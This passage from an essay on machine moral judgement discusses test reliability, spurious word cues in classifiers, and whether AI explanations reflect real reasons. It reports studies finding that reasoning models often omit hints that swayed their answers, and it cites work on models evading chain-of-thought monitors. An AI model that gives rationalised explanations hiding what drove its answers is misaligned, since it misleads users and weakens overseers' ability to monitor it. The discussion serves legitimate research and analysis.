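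A more practical argument sets consciousness aside. Even if everyone agreed on the right verdict in every case, we would still need evidence that a system will give it in cases nobody has tested. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, think this will be difficult whether or not machines become conscious. A machine without consciousness may lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. A conscious machine may have moral standing of its own, which raises the question of whether we may create it to do our bidding.

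There is also a statistical difficulty. If a system errs with probability $e$ in each case, independently of the others, its chance of passing $n$ tests without a mistake is

$$(1-e)^n$$

A system that errs once in 1,000 cases therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 3,000 in a row right. So the two classifiers' perfect scores are fairly good evidence that they err less than once in every 1,000 of the newspaper's reports. But at a million cases a year, an error rate only slightly lower than that would still produce nearly 1,000 wrong verdicts.

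The formula also holds only if future cases resemble the tests. Suppose that 40 per cent of the reported acts are wrong, and the newspaper's editor tells staff to write "survivor" instead of "victim". The word classifier will now label every act acceptable, and its error rate will rise from zero to 40 per cent. The harm classifier will be unaffected. Someone who cares only about correct verdicts therefore has a good reason to find out what the verdicts depend on, since that affects how long they will stay correct.

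### When a model states its reasons

Language models can give reasons for their verdicts, so they appear to have the four abilities on Hills's list that the harm classifier lacks. But we could connect the word classifier to a program that writes a fluent paragraph about harm whenever the verdict is "wrong". The paragraph would usually be true and might be helpful, although harm played no part in the verdict.

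Researchers at Anthropic tested for this kind of mismatch in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and selected the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had evidently influenced these answers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The questions were not about morality, and newer models may do better or worse.

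A model's written reasoning may be more trustworthy when the model needs it to compute an answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes this kind of reasoning from reasoning that rationalises an answer. A model that has to multiply two long numbers in writing will usually reveal its steps. Most moral test cases are a sentence or two long, and models can label them without writing any reasoning, so any explanations the models give are more likely to be rationalisations.

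People rationalise too, if the psychologists are right about intuition. A person who invents an explanation is more misleading than the nurse, who admits that she cannot explain her verdict, and so is a model whose explanation omits the hint. Listeners will use these explanations to predict later verdicts. If a model's explanation for judging an act wrong is that it caused harm, we expect the same verdict on the poisoned tea.

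*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It calls the difficulty of telling real moral reasoning from an imitation the facsimile problem, and recommends adversarial tests that an imitation would probably fail. The last two rows of the table at the start would be a simple test of this kind. They separate harm from the word that normally accompanies it, so only a classifier that responds to harm gets both right.

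Someone had to suspect the word "victim" before writing those rows, though. A model may depend on a combination of words that no tester would think of, and testers can't search every combination. Researchers can narrow the search by looking inside the model for features that affect its verdicts, as they have done with units that respond to dogs and curves. A model that passed both kinds of test would have moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense. The harm classifier would have some too, within its narrow range. But passing the tests would not show that either system acted for a reason or cared about anyone.

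### Predicting, advising and deciding alone

How much this matters depends on what people use the system for. An editor who wants to predict which stories will outrage readers needs a system that matches the readers' verdicts, including the unfair ones. Moral understanding might even make its predictions worse. The word classifier would be good enough as long as readers condemned the acts it flagged and someone retested it whenever the newspaper changed its style.

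Advice is different because the person who receives it can contribute some of the understanding. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is flagrant. Jones thinks he should have trusted the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see why. Hills agrees that someone like Peter may do better to accept moral testimony than to rely on his own poor judgement. Philosophy Etc's *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) also accepts that testimony provides knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that relying on it can be less than ideal without being bad.

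Suppose Peter asks a language model about a remark, and it gives him reasons he can check. It then matters little whether those reasons caused the model's verdict, just as a proof is no less valid if the person who copied it did not understand it. If he cannot follow the reasons and defers to the model, he needs evidence that it is reliable about remarks of this kind, and it matters again what its verdicts depend on. Sparrow's Adam also defers, though he could have used the same app to find considerations he had missed.

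When a system decides alone, nobody checks its reasons before it acts. It has to be reliable in unfamiliar situations, or at least recognise them and hand the decision to a person, which Dörfler and Cuthbert regard as one of the trickiest things to do. Someone must also answer for its mistakes. Sparrow assigns this responsibility to the designers or the users, and thinks that if the stakes are high enough, their inability to anticipate what the system will face may be a strong reason not to use it.

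In some settings, accuracy and a responsible designer may not be enough. Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked under a kind of contract, which covers only attackers who can understand the value of a human life. An autonomous weapon would break that contract even if it chose its targets perfectly. The argument relies on a disputed theory of war, which holds that soldiers on both sides have equal rights to kill each other, but it usefully draws attention to what the affected people have agreed to. A diabetic who wears an automatic insulin pump has agreed to let a machine choose her dose, but not to let it decide whether she or another patient gets the last of the insulin.
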